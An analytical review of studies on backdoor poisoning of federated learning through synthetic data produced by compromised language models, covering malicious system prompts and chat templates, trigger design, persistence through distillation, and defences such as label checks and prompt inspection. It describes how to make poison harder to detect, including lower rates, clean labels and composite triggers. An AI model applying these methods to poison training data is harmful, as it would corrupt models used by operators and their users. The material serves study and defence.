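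An attacker who used this route to poison a labelled dataset would face two further problems. First, a backdoor in the generator stays inactive until its trigger appears in the generator's input, and a server that writes its own requests is unlikely to include a rare trigger. The attacker would need a backdoor that responds to something ordinary, such as the word "cat". Second, the server labels each picture with what it requested, so if it requests a dog and receives a dog with a tennis ball, the label "dog" will be correct. To produce the same poisoned example as the language model did, the generator would have to draw a dog with a ball when the server requests a cat, and anyone who looked at a few of the pictures might notice the mismatch.

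### Whether the flaw lies in the model or the channel

*A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) counts attacks through the prompt as backdoors, in a category called "without fine-tuning". But a poisoned prompt and poisoned weights need different repairs. A developer can tell them apart by giving the same weights a prompt from a trusted author. If the trigger stops working, the fault was somewhere between the developer and the model. This would happen with GPT-4 in *DecodingTrust*, whereas the trigger would still work in the models that Kandpal and colleagues altered.

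If the channel is at fault, the defence is to control who can write into the prompt. In Li and colleagues' 2023 paper, the server obtains an open-source language model that comes with a malicious system prompt. The server could discard that prompt and write its own, because a system prompt is not part of the weights. In the later paper, the attacker can read the server's queries to the foundation model and insert instructions into them. The server could compare the prompts it meant to send with those the model received. However, an attacker who can change queries in transit may also be able to change the answers, and could then insert the poisoned examples directly, without getting the model to produce them. The prompt attack is most useful to an attacker who can write the prompt but cannot change the output, such as someone who publishes a custom assistant.

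The opposite view is that the model should refuse to apply such a rule, whoever sends it. This is hard because many honest prompts contain similar rules. A company may want every message that mentions an invoice number sent to the billing department, and a model that ignored such rules would be less useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that training a model to resist malicious instructions would also make it worse at following legitimate ones. They tested a partial remedy, a reminder from the user before each input to ignore the malicious rule, which lowered the ASR in most cases. When the trigger was the meaning of a message instead of a particular word, the average for the models other than GPT-4 fell from 98.0% to 61.7%. With a one-word trigger, however, GPT-3.5's ASR fell only from 99.8% to 98.5%.

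A separate model can inspect the prompt before anyone uses it. Zhang and colleagues inserted a trigger rule into 198 real prompts from OpenAI's store of custom assistants and had language models check them sentence by sentence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found every rule, but they also flagged 5.8% and 7.7% of the clean prompts. Even the lower rate would produce 174,000 false alarms across the store's 3 million assistants. For a federated server that uses one or two prompts, a false alarm would take only a few minutes of reading to check.

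Inspection works less well against an attacker who expects it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 recognised all the plainly stated rules from Zhang and colleagues' attack and raised no false alarms. The automatically refined instructions went undetected in 60% to 100% of checks, with only five checks per setting. Chen and colleagues propose that an auditor extract every conditional rule from a prompt and compare the model's answers with and without the condition. This could expose a rule that looks harmless but has a harmful effect, but false demonstrations contain no stated rule to extract.

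A server that generates training data can also check that data for poisoning, whatever the cause. It could have a different model, reached through a different channel, relabel a sample of the examples. This would expose errors such as a favourable review marked "negative" or a dog marked "cat". A word or object shared by most of the examples with conflicting labels would point to the trigger.

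## Poisoned synthetic data used to start federated training

In a paper presented at NeurIPS 2023, Li and colleagues used a compromised language model to poison the examples a federated server uses to train its starting model. The attack works only if the server relies on generated examples, but there are good reasons to build a server that way.

### Why a server generates its own training data

Federated learning works poorly when clients hold very different data, because their updates pull the model in conflicting directions. Some servers add public data to steady the training, but suitable data can be hard to find. *GPT-FL* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) generates synthetic data instead.

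1. The clients tell the server the names of their classes, such as "airplane", but not how many examples they have of each.
2. A language model expands each name into varied descriptions, and an image or audio generator turns these into examples.
3. The server trains a model on the examples.
4. The clients start from that model and train it on their private data in the usual federated way.

Zhang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, very unevenly among 100 clients. Ordinary federated averaging was 71.2% accurate, and GPT-FL was 82.2% accurate. On pictures of 102 kinds of flower, the accuracies were 30.3% and 70.6%. The synthetic examples do not have to be very good. A model trained only on synthetic speech scored 26.2 at recognising spoken commands, but after federated training it scored 81.9, compared with 73.7 for a model that started from random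 weights. But with a different method of combining updates, the advantage almost disappeared (83.5 against 83.0).

To explain the gains, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the clients' updates disagree:

$$\Delta_S=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2}{\big\lVert\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i\big\rVert^2}$$

Here Δ_i is the change that client i makes to the weights, and S is the set of clients in the round. If two clients both return the change (1, 0), the result is 2/4 = 0.5. If one returns (1, 0) and the other (−0.6, 0.8), the changes partly cancel, giving 2/0.8 = 2.5. Early in training, this measure was lower with GPT-FL's starting model than with random weights, so the clients' changes cancelled less and the model improved faster.

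Google has used a similar method for Gboard, its phone keyboard. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, had a language model select web text that people might discuss on their phones, rewrite some of it as chat, and invent more conversations. They trained a small next-word predictor on the result, then continued with federated training on phones in the United States and India, where they estimated that about 13 million and 8 million devices were available, respectively. Before federated training, the predictor was 19% to 23% more accurate, in relative terms, on users' real typing than one trained on ordinary web text. After federated training, the advantage was slight, according to Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*. The two publications show that a single generated dataset can influence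 a model on millions of phones, though neither involves an attack.

### One starting model for every client

Li and colleagues built their attack on GPT-FL. A malicious prompt makes the language model add a trigger to some of the synthetic examples it generates and give them false labels. The server trains its starting model on all the examples, so the model learns the backdoor along with the task. The server then sends that model to every client.

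Federated averaging does not dilute a backdoor that all the clients start with. If w₀ stands for the starting weights and δ_k for the change that client k makes to them, the first average is

$$w_1=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_0+\delta_k)=w_0+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,\delta_k$$

where n_k/n is client k's share of the data in that round. The starting weights come through whole, whereas a malicious client's change counts only in proportion to its share. The honest clients' changes can still weaken a backdoor in w₀, because they train on clean data.

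Li and colleagues tested three tasks, each with 10,000 synthetic examples. GPT-4 generated film reviews in two classes and news items in four, and Dall-E generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. The server trained DistilBERT on the text and ResNet-18 on the pictures before 50 rounds of federated averaging. Each round included 10 clients in the cross-silo setting and 15 clients drawn by the server from 100 in the cross-device setting. The trigger was a meaningless word at the end of a review, an irrelevant sentence about watching a film at the end of a news item, or a tennis ball in a picture of a dog.

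The paper gives the poisoning rate as 20% of the synthetic data, but the GPT-4 instructions in its appendix specify 10%. In a later study, Li and colleagues define their 20% as a share of the examples outside the target class. By that definition, 20% would be roughly 10% of the whole review dataset, because about half the reviews are positive, so the two figures may describe the same data. For the news dataset, which has four classes, it would be 15%, which matches neither figure. The text datasets therefore contained between 1,000 and 2,000 poisoned examples each.

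### Server-side and client-side poisoning compared

Li and colleagues compared their attack with two baselines, one with no attack and one in which a single client poisoned its own data with the same trigger. Both baselines began from a model trained on the synthetic data without the triggered examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the text tasks.

| Task and client data | Clients | No attack | One poisoned client | Poisoned starting model |
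|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, IID | 100 | 1.15% | 7.53% | 93.76% |
| News, non-IID | 100 | 2.26% | 7.22% | 96.09% |
| News, IID | 10 | 0.73% | 98.92% | 95.57% |
| News, non-IID | 10 | 1.43% | 98.54% | 98.98% |
| Reviews, IID | 100 | 22.29% | 65.76% | 99.77% |
| Reviews, non-IID | 100 | 11.03% | 63.74% | 99.54% |
| Reviews, IID | 10 | 42.11% | 100.00% | 99.77% |
| Reviews, non-IID | 10 | 25.45% | 100.00% | 99.77% |

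Accuracy on clean inputs was at most about 1.2 percentage points lower with the poisoned starting model than without the attack, so a routine accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor.

One malicious client did about as well as a poisoned starting model when there were 10 clients, but it had little effect on the news task when there were 100. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to how rarely the server selects the malicious client, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, the malicious client in the 10-client setup contributes a tenth of the average in each of the 50 rounds, for a total of 5. With 100 clients, it joins 7.5 rounds on average and contributes a fifteenth each time, for a total of 0.5. Its total influence is therefore a tenth as large, and honest clients have an average of nearly six rounds between its appearances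 to undo its effect.

Luck also affects the result with 100 clients. About 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), the server does not draw the poisoned client in any of the last ten rounds, so training ends with at least ten clean rounds. Li and colleagues give a single figure for each setting and do not report how much it varies between runs. The gap of 86 points on IID news is too large for luck alone to explain, but the exact figures for the poisoned client deserve little weight.

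The comparison also uses a weak version of the client-side attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a single round through model replacement, in which the malicious client scales up its update. Li and colleagues cite this method, but their own poisoned client did not scale up its update. Their results therefore show that a poisoned starting model beats ordinary poisoning by one client in a large federation, but not that it beats the strongest attack available to that client.

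Real federations of phones can be far larger. In a 2019 footnote, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* puts them at 10 million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 joining each round. If the server draws 1,000 of 10 million clients each round, a particular client has only about a 10% chance of joining at all in 1,000 rounds. A poisoned starting model, however, reaches every client that joins, whatever the size of the federation.

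But large federations also tend to train for longer. Wu and colleagues describe thousands of rounds as typical, compared with 50 in this experiment. Li and colleagues expected the backdoor to survive because a good starting model needs few rounds to converge. They had the clients train at half the server's learning rate, which probably helped preserve the backdoor. In the 100-client text experiments, the ASR fell only slightly over the 50 rounds. But in an image experiment from their later study, it fell to about 10% when the poison was present only at the start. The success on text is therefore not good evidence that a backdoor would survive thousands of rounds on phones.

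### Film reviews that an unattacked model already gets wrong

With one poisoned client, the ASR was 65.76% on the review task and 7.53% on the news task. The review figure includes ordinary mistakes, which count as successes in a two-class task. Even the unattacked model gave the attacker's label to 22.29% of the triggered reviews.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, propose subtracting the unattacked rate:

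$$\mathrm{ASRD}=\left|\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}\right|$$

This leaves 43.5 points for the poisoned client on the review task and 6.4 on the news task, both with 100 clients and IID data. Subtraction can also understate an attack. With 10 clients and IID data, the unattacked rate on reviews was 42.11%, so no attack could score more than 57.89 points. The poisoned starting model scored 57.66, which is almost the maximum. Another way to allow for the baseline is to ask what share of the remaining room the attack used:

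$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}$$

On this measure, the poisoned starting model scores 99.6% in that setting. With 100 clients and IID data, it scores 99.7%, compared with 56% for the single poisoned client. The starting model therefore still has the advantage, but the raw figures overstate the client's success on reviews.

The baseline also varied from 11% to 42% across the four review settings, although the unattacked models' clean accuracy differed by only about four points. Shen, Jiang and colleagues inserted a trigger word into reviews from the same dataset and found a rate of 8.92% for an ordinary BERT model. Li and colleagues do not explain why their unattacked models were so much easier to mislead. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two review settings could come from whatever made the baseline vary. The news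 results are easier to interpret because their baseline was always low.

### Dogs, cats and a tennis ball

The attack was less successful on pictures, which Li and colleagues tested only with 100 clients. The ASR here is the share of pictures of dogs with a tennis ball that the model classified as cats.

| Client data and measure | No attack | One poisoned client | Poisoned starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
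| IID, ASR | 8.13% | 5.95% | 74.43% |
| IID, clean accuracy | 68.97% | 66.02% | 65.16% |
| Non-IID, ASR | 0.59% | 10.80% | 78.59% |
| Non-IID, clean accuracy | 56.12% | 51.26% | 51.68% |

Clean accuracy fell by about four points with the poisoned starting model, more than in the text tasks. It also fell by three to five points with one poisoned client, even though that client barely planted a backdoor, so some of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs.

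Li and colleagues attribute the lower ASR to the backdoor's design. In the text tasks, the trigger redirected every other class to the target, but in the picture task it redirected only dogs, which they consider less robust. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the review task also had only one class to redirect, positive reviews, and its ASR was above 99%. Another difference is that the meaningless word was identical in every review, while a tennis ball can vary in size, position and lighting. Dall-E's pictures may also have looked less like the clients' photographs than GPT-4's reviews looked like real ones. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

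### Who could write the server's prompt

The threat model is the weakest part of the study. Li and colleagues assume an open-source model that comes with a malicious system prompt, but in their experiments they used GPT-4 and wrote the malicious prompt themselves. A server operator who used GPT-4 directly would normally write the system prompt, so anyone else would first need access to the operator's account or software. An employee or someone who supplies the operator's data-generation program might have that access.

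An outsider could more plausibly tamper with the prompts of an open model. The downloaded file often includes a chat template, a small program that arranges each conversation in the format the model expects. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that someone who redistributes a model can alter this template to add hidden instructions without changing the weights. They did not test whether such instructions could poison a synthetic dataset. Still, their result makes the 2023 assumption more realistic, because an altered template can change what the model receives even when the operator's system prompt is clean.

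An operator could also rent the generator from a company that sets the system prompt and keeps it secret. The operator could then judge the generator only by the examples it produces. GPT-FL suits this arrangement because Zhang and colleagues treat the generator as an outside service.

In Li and colleagues' later study, the attacker tampers with the server's queries, which fits a commercial model better than a compromised download does. Li and colleagues call the attack "external", but it requires more access than that word might suggest.

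### Whether anyone would notice the labels

Synthetic data, such as a file of generated reviews, is the only training data in a federated system that the operator can read. Clients' data is private, so the operator cannot check its labels. Xu and Zhang mention as an advantage of synthetic data that developers can inspect it before training.

At the poisoning rates in Li and colleagues' study, a brief look at the synthetic data would probably reveal the poisoning. GPT-4 wrote the reviews in batches of 50. If 10% were poisoned, an average batch would contain five favourable reviews that are labelled "negative" and end in the same meaningless word. The chance that a random sample of 50 contained no poisoned reviews would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

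Software could also find the text triggers. Shen, Jiang and colleagues note that inserted words and sentences make a text less fluent, so checking its perplexity can easily expose them. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (Chen and Dai, 2020) describes another method, which searches the training data for frequent words that influence the classifier unusually strongly. It looks for patterns such as a meaningless word that appears in a thousand reviews, nearly all labelled "negative".

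Li and colleagues did not test manual inspection, automatic checks of the data, or federated defences in this paper. They argue that federated defences would fail because every client behaves normally, and that the attack is hard to detect because there has been little research on the robustness of foundation models. But an operator can reject a dataset full of false labels without showing that the generator is compromised.

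A more careful attacker could poison fewer examples. Dai, Chen and Li (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, reached an ASR of about 95% with a trigger sentence in 100 examples, or 1% of the data. At that rate, a random sample of 50 would miss the poison about 60% of the time. But they trained their classifier on a single central dataset, so the backdoor did not have to persist through any federated rounds. Li and colleagues' first study used only one poisoning rate, so it cannot show how far an attacker could lower that rate.

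An attacker could also keep the labels correct, so that checking them would reveal nothing wrong. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports an ASR close to 100% on one set of film reviews with 1% to 2% of the data poisoned, and about 60% on hate speech with 10% poisoned. However, the trigger in these tests was a style of writing, and Shen, Jiang and colleagues found that such styles misled unattacked models on 79% to 85% of another set of film reviews. Much of the reported success may therefore not come from a backdoor.

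Checking labels would not help with a model like Gboard's, because a next-word predictor learns from unlabeled text. The dataset is also much larger, with about 40 million synthetic conversations as well as the filtered web text. If 1% of the conversations contained a trigger, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include some. But if only one in 10,000 did, the sample would miss all of the roughly 4,000 poisoned conversations about 90% of the time.

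## Poisoned synthetic data reused in every federated round

A federated server that has generated synthetic data for its starting model can reuse that data in every later round. Clients can then learn from one another by comparing their models' predictions on it, without revealing their private data. If the synthetic data is poisoned, each reuse can also restore the backdoor after clean training has weakened it. Xi Li, Chen Wu and Jiaqi Wang, who also worked on the 2023 attack on the starting model, tested two systems that reuse synthetic data this way.

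### Clients that exchange predictions

Some clients want to design their own model or keep its design private, so the server cannot average their weights. FedMD, a method from 2019, lets such clients exchange predictions instead. Each client runs its model on the same public examples, and the server averages the raw scores the models give each class. The method works poorly if the public examples differ much from the clients' private data, which is another reason to generate the public examples with a foundation model.

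*Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024) describes an attack on such a system, called Fed-EBD. As in the 2023 attack, a malicious prompt makes a language model add a trigger and a false label to some of the examples it generates. Training then runs as follows.

1. The server sends the synthetic dataset to the clients. Each client trains its model on the dataset, including the false labels, and then on its own private data.
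2. In each round, the participating clients run their models on the synthetic examples and send the scores to the server.
3. The server averages the scores and sends the averages back.
4. Each client trains its model to match the averages, then trains it again on private data.

The averages and the loss in step 4 are

$$\hat z(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i(x)\qquad\qquad L_i=\sum_{x\in D_0}D_{KL}\big(z_i(x),\hat z(x)\big)$$

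where z_i(x) stands for client i's scores for example x, N is the number of clients and D₀ is the synthetic dataset, with its triggered examples. The loss does not contain the labels. Only step 1 uses the false labels, so from then on the backdoor depends on what the clients' models predict.

A client can lose the backdoor and then get it back, as this invented example shows. Each client's model classifies a picture of a dog with the trigger, and d is the model's score for the attacker's label minus its score for "dog". Every client starts with d = 4. After private training, three clients have values of 3, 1 and −1, so the third client's model now correctly answers "dog". The average is 1, so when the third client matches it, its model gives the attacker's label again.

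The first client's value meanwhile falls from 3 to 1. Matching an average spreads the backdoor evenly among the clients, but this loss doesn't raise the average. The formula supports only the claim that distillation keeps individual clients from losing the backdoor while most of the others still have it. Li and colleagues go further and argue that each round of distillation reinforces the backdoor.

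### Fed-EBD with 50 clients and with five

The experiments used the same three tasks as in 2023, with 10,000 synthetic examples for each. The attacker poisoned 20% of the examples in every class except the target class. The image dataset has ten classes of 1,000 images, so 1,800 images were poisoned, or 18% of the dataset.

The text triggers were the same meaningless word and irrelevant sentence as in the earlier study, but the image trigger was a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of the picture instead of a tennis ball. An image generator could hardly produce such a precise mark from a written description, so the researchers probably added it afterwards. If so, the image results show what poisoned data does once a server has it, but they are little evidence of whether a compromised language model could produce that data.

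Li and colleagues varied the clients' architectures by adding one to three layers of different widths to DistilBERT or ResNet-18. The models therefore differed only near the output, much less than models designed by separate companies would.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after 50 rounds. The server drew five of the 50 clients each round in the larger federation, while all five clients took part in every round in the smaller one. "One client" means a single client poisoned its private data with the same trigger.

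| Task and client data | 50 clients: no attack | 50 clients: one client | 50 clients: Fed-EBD | 5 clients: no attack | 5 clients: one client | 5 clients: Fed-EBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, IID | 32.61% | 0.13% | 98.06% | 19.05% | 83.06% | 73.02% |
| Reviews, non-IID | 4.28% | 0.01% | 86.01% | 6.04% | 74.10% | 63.92% |
| News, IID | 1.03% | 0.37% | 80.83% | 0.86% | 80.29% | 61.13% |
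| News, non-IID | 0.09% | 0.31% | 72.22% | 2.05% | 41.85% | 19.82% |
| Pictures, IID | 2.83% | 2.81% | 79.39% | 2.26% | 18.98% | 79.52% |
| Pictures, non-IID | 7.48% | 7.42% | 83.76% | 7.67% | 8.13% | 87.43% |

With 50 clients, Fed-EBD did far better than a single poisoned client on every task. With five clients, it still did much better on pictures but did worse in all four text settings. On non-IID news, it reached only 19.82%, compared with 41.85% for the poisoned client. Fed-EBD lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points on text and by about five points on non-IID pictures, from 48.24% to 43.01% with 50 clients and from 44.06% to 39.26% with five.

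An attack through a single client can succeed in a federation of five because that client's scores make up a fifth of every average. Suppose its model gives a triggered example d = 10 and the other four each give d = −2. The average is (10 − 8)/5 = 0.4, which is still in the attacker's favour, and all five models then learn to match it.

With 50 clients, the poisoned client joins only about one round in ten. For this baseline, Li and colleagues put triggered examples with correct labels into the public dataset. They meant to help the attacker, since a client can share its predictions on triggered examples only if the public dataset contains some. But training on those examples also led every model to ignore the trigger from the start, and the honest clients' predictions reinforced this whenever the poisoned client was absent. This explains why the ASR on reviews was 0.13% with a poisoned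 client and 32.61% with no attack. An attacker in a real federation would probably not face such a dataset, so the 98-point gap on IID reviews exaggerates the advantage of Fed-EBD.

Less clean training may explain why Fed-EBD did better on text with 50 clients than with five. With 50 clients, each takes part in about five of the 50 rounds and holds a tenth as much private data as it would with five. If a client goes through all its data each time, it trains on about a hundredth as many private examples over the 50 rounds, so there is far less clean training to weaken the backdoor. But the same should hold for images, where the ASR was about equal in the two federations.

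Li and colleagues repeated the experiments with identical architectures and describe the results as consistent with the first set. With five clients, however, each attack now had the higher ASR in two of the four text settings. The poisoned client led on IID reviews (94.68% against 92.61%) and IID news (78.83% against 49.91%), while Fed-EBD led on non-IID reviews (76.94% against 65.13%) and non-IID news (75.82% against 48.54%). Fed-EBD's ASR had risen from 19.82% to 75.82% on non-IID news and fallen by 17 points on IID pictures. Each figure seems to come from one run, so some of these changes may be chance, and a difference of 10 or 20 points between two cells of the table is weak evidence that one attack is stronger.

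Fed-EBD also worked with less poison. With five clients and IID images, a poisoning rate of 5% still gave an ASR of about 75%. That is 450 images out of 10,000, and a random sample of 50 would have about a 10% chance of containing none of them. At the original rate of 20%, the sample would almost certainly contain several. But in FedMD the server sends the dataset to every client, so more people could inspect it.

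Servers sometimes use only part of the public dataset in each round to save time and bandwidth. When Li and colleagues cut the share from 100% to as little as 20%, the attack success rate fell by no more than 12%.

### Distillation on the server

In their second study, *Vulnerabilities of Foundation Model Integrated Federated Learning Under Adversarial Threats* (2024), Wu, Li and Wang kept the synthetic data on the server. The study appeared at the IJCNN conference in 2025 as *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*. It builds on FedDF, a 2020 method in which clients return their weights and the server does the distillation. The server first trains a starting model on the poisoned data, or several if the clients use different architectures. Each round then has four steps.

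1. The selected clients train the current model on their clean private data, which weakens the backdoor.
2. They return their weights, and the server averages the models that have the same architecture.
3. The server runs the clients' models on the poisoned synthetic data and averages their scores. On triggered examples, the models that still have the backdoor agree on the attacker's label.
4. The server trains each averaged model on the same data, to match both the clients' scores and the labels. This restores the backdoor, and the server sends the result to the clients for the next round.

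In step 4 the server minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D_{\text{syn}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{syn}}}\Big\{\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(G(x),y\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\tau^2 D_{KL}\big(\sigma(G(x)/\tau),\,\sigma(\bar g(x)/\tau)\big)\Big\}$$

G is the model being trained, y the label in the synthetic dataset, ḡ the average of the clients' scores, τ the temperature and σ the function that turns scores into probabilities. The first term rewards the model for giving the dataset's label, and the second for matching the clients' predictions. Wu and colleagues set α to 0.2, which gives the labels a weight of 0.2 and the clients' predictions a weight of 0.8. Unlike in Fed-EBD, training uses the false labels in every round.

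The effect on one triggered picture is easy to work out at a temperature of 1, if the second term treats the clients' probabilities as the target. Suppose that the clients' averaged scores give the attacker's label a probability of q. The loss is then lowest when the server's model gives it

$$p=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,q$$

If clean training has reduced q to 50%, the server's training raises it to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The false labels can therefore raise the average, which distillation in Fed-EBD could not do.

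The next table shows the ASR on images when all clients had the same architecture. CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. In each round, the server drew 10 clients when there were 100 in the federation and eight when there were 20. In smaller federations, every client took part.

| Dataset and client data | Clients | No attack | Client-side poisoning | Poisoned synthetic data |
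|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 100 | 3.87% | 3.96% | 96.36% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 100 | 7.63% | 8.08% | 93.54% |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 20 | 0.52% | 7.28% | 89.58% |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 20 | 0.53% | 2.65% | 81.64% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 10 | 1.96% | 40.58% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 10 | 11.25% | 29.44% | 92.13% |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 5 | 0.33% | 63.87% | 87.31% |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 5 | 0.41% | 19.60% | 83.37% |

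The attack worked in every setting, with success rates between 81.64% and 96.36%, and clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. Clients with different architectures were just as vulnerable, with success rates between 85.23% and 96.45%. The rates without the attack are low, so ordinary mistakes explain very little of its success.

The comparison with client-side poisoning has the same flaw as before. For that baseline, Wu and colleagues again added triggered examples with correct labels to the synthetic data, and here the server trained on them in every round. This repeatedly trained the model to ignore the trigger, which counteracted the client-side attack.

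Wu and colleagues' only test on text used news items and 10 clients. With identical architectures, the attack success rate was 76.07% on IID data and 71.00% on non-IID data. With different architectures, it was 79.17% on IID data and 76.96% on non-IID data.

### Poison at the start, in distillation, or in both

Wu and colleagues also tested the two uses of the synthetic data separately, which gives the best evidence in any of these studies on why the backdoor persists. They ran three versions of the attack on CIFAR-10, with 10 clients, IID data and identical architectures. The first used the poisoned data both to train the starting model and for distillation. The second used it only to train the starting model, then distilled on the same data without the triggered pictures. The third trained the starting model on clean data and used the poisoned data only for distillation.

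The table sets the results beside an invented calculation. It assumes that each round of clean training leaves 90% of the probability that the clients give to the attacker's label. With ρ = 0.9 for that share, the probability after each round of poisoned distillation is

$$p_{r+1}=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\rho\,p_r$$

Without triggered pictures in the distillation data, it is simply ρp_r.

| Where the server used the poisoned data | Measured ASR | Invented: round 1 | Invented: round 5 | Invented: round 20 |
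|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model and distillation | Above 80% throughout | 92% | 77% | 71% |
| Distillation only | Took about 40 rounds to reach 80% | 20% | 58% | 71% |
| Starting model only | High at first, then fell to about 10% | 90% | 59% | 12% |

The invented figures are probabilities for a single picture, so they can match the measured rates only in direction. They show how labels that slightly strengthen the backdoor in each round can offset steady forgetting, and why the backdoor reaches about the same level whether or not it was there at the start.

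In this experiment, the backdoor persisted only while the distillation data was poisoned. The poisoned start mainly saved time, since the attack also worked without it after 40 rounds. That time matters to an attacker if the operator stops training early. The last row is encouraging for an operator who discovers the poison halfway through, because the backdoor faded without any special treatment once a clean dataset replaced the poisoned one. The operator would still have to keep training for long enough.

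Distillation data without the trigger does little to preserve a backdoor, and more recent evidence from language models supports this. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled each of six backdoored Llama 2 models into a clean model with 7 billion parameters, using ordinary instructions in which the triggers were rare or absent. The backdoored models complied with between 10.3% and 93.3% of harmful requests that contained their trigger, but none of the students complied with more than 5.7%. The backdoored model with the highest rate came from Rando and Tramèr's study of poisoned human feedback, and its student complied with only 2.0%.

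An attacker who plans for distillation can make a backdoor more likely to pass to the student. De Muri and colleagues built triggers from several common words that often occur separately in popular training sets but seldom together. Each word alone slightly shifted the teacher's probabilities towards the harmful behaviour, and the students learned enough from these shifts to reach an attack success rate of up to about 60%. The synthetic data in the federated experiments used a single unusual trigger, so cleaning the data removed every trace of it. A composite trigger might survive the same cleaning if its separate words stayed in the data.

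### Why the backdoor took 40 rounds to build up

When the starting model is clean, the clients' predictions work against the false labels. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes this conflict for an ordinary teacher and student. A clean teacher gives a triggered picture its true class, so the loss term for matching the teacher pulls the student away from the attacker's label. In the federated system, the clients are the teacher, and their predictions have the larger weight. After one round of the invented calculation, the attacker's label has a probability of only 20%, and the model still answers correctly. The clients start the next round from that slightly altered model, so their predictions oppose the false labels a little less.

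The calculated value passes 50% within five rounds, much sooner than in the experiment. The calculation assumes that the server trains its model until the loss cannot fall any further, but a real server trains only briefly in each round.

Ma and colleagues also found a way for an attacker to avoid the conflict. They altered pictures of deer very slightly until a clean teacher classified them as frogs, then added a white square and kept the pictures that the teacher still classified as frogs. The labels now matched the teacher's output, and the student learned to classify pictures with the square as frogs. They did not test this in a federated system. If it works there, poisoned distillation data might take effect much sooner, even if the starting model is clean. The attacker would need a model similar enough to the clients' for both to misclassify the altered pictures, and could hardly produce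 such pictures through a language model's prompt alone.

### More weight on the false labels, less success

Wu and colleagues say the backdoor persists because the clients all started with it and so agree on the attacker's label, and because the server's training on the false labels strengthens the link again in each round. Some of their other tests fit this account. The ASR rose with the poisoning rate and exceeded 80% once the rate was above 10%, or 900 pictures. It fell slightly when the clients trained more relative to the server, but stayed above 80% even with two and a half times as many passes through the data on the clients' side.

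The test of α does not fit. If the false labels strengthen the backdoor, giving them more weight should raise the ASR. In the invented calculation, the probability eventually settles at

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-(1-\alpha)\rho}$$

which is 71% for α = 0.2 and 98% for α = 0.8. But Wu and colleagues found that the ASR fell from 85% to 65% as α rose beyond 0.6.

Fed-EBD's results support the same conclusion. Its distillation ignores the labels, so α = 0, and under the formula the backdoor should fade to nothing. But on images, Fed-EBD still had an ASR of about 80% after 50 rounds. Either private training hardly weakened the backdoor in those experiments, or copying predictions on triggered images preserves it better than the formula implies.

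These results suggest that the clients' agreement does more to sustain an existing backdoor than the labels do. The labels must still matter when the starting model is clean, because nothing else in the system could then introduce the backdoor. The ASR may fall at high α because the labels tie the trigger to Dall-E's pictures, while the clients' models have also learned from real photographs like those in the test set. A model that copies the clients might then respond to the trigger more reliably in photographs. Measuring the ASR separately on synthetic and real pictures at each α would test this guess.

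### Why a poisoned start was enough in 2023

The fall to 10% contrasts with the 2023 study, in which Li and colleagues poisoned only the starting model and the backdoor survived 50 rounds of clean training on both images and text. The two experiments on CIFAR-10 with IID data are the most comparable.

| | 2023 study | Later study, poisoned start only |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in each round | 15 of 100 | 10 of 10 |
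| Private pictures available in each round | About 7,500 | About 50,000 |
| Trigger | Tennis ball in the scene | Small patch, as in *BadNets* |
| Classes that the trigger redirects | Dogs only | All nine other classes |
| What the server does after averaging | Sends out the model | Distils on clean synthetic pictures first |
| Final ASR | 74.43% | About 10% |

Any of these differences could have contributed. The clients in the later study had almost seven times as much clean data to train on in each round, which should weaken a backdoor faster. Making a model label dogs as cats may also be easier to sustain than making it label nine dissimilar classes as one, because dogs and cats are already hard for a model to tell apart. The extra distillation on clean pictures may have helped erase the backdoor. Neither study tested these explanations. The later study did not test a poisoned start without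 distillation, so its results cannot separate the effect of the clients' training from that of the server's.

The number of clients cannot fully explain the results for text, because in the 2023 study the backdoor also survived on news items when all 10 clients joined every round. The clients trained DistilBERT at one hundredth of the learning rate they used for ResNet-18. This may have left DistilBERT's backdoor largely untouched, although learning rates are hard to compare across such different models.

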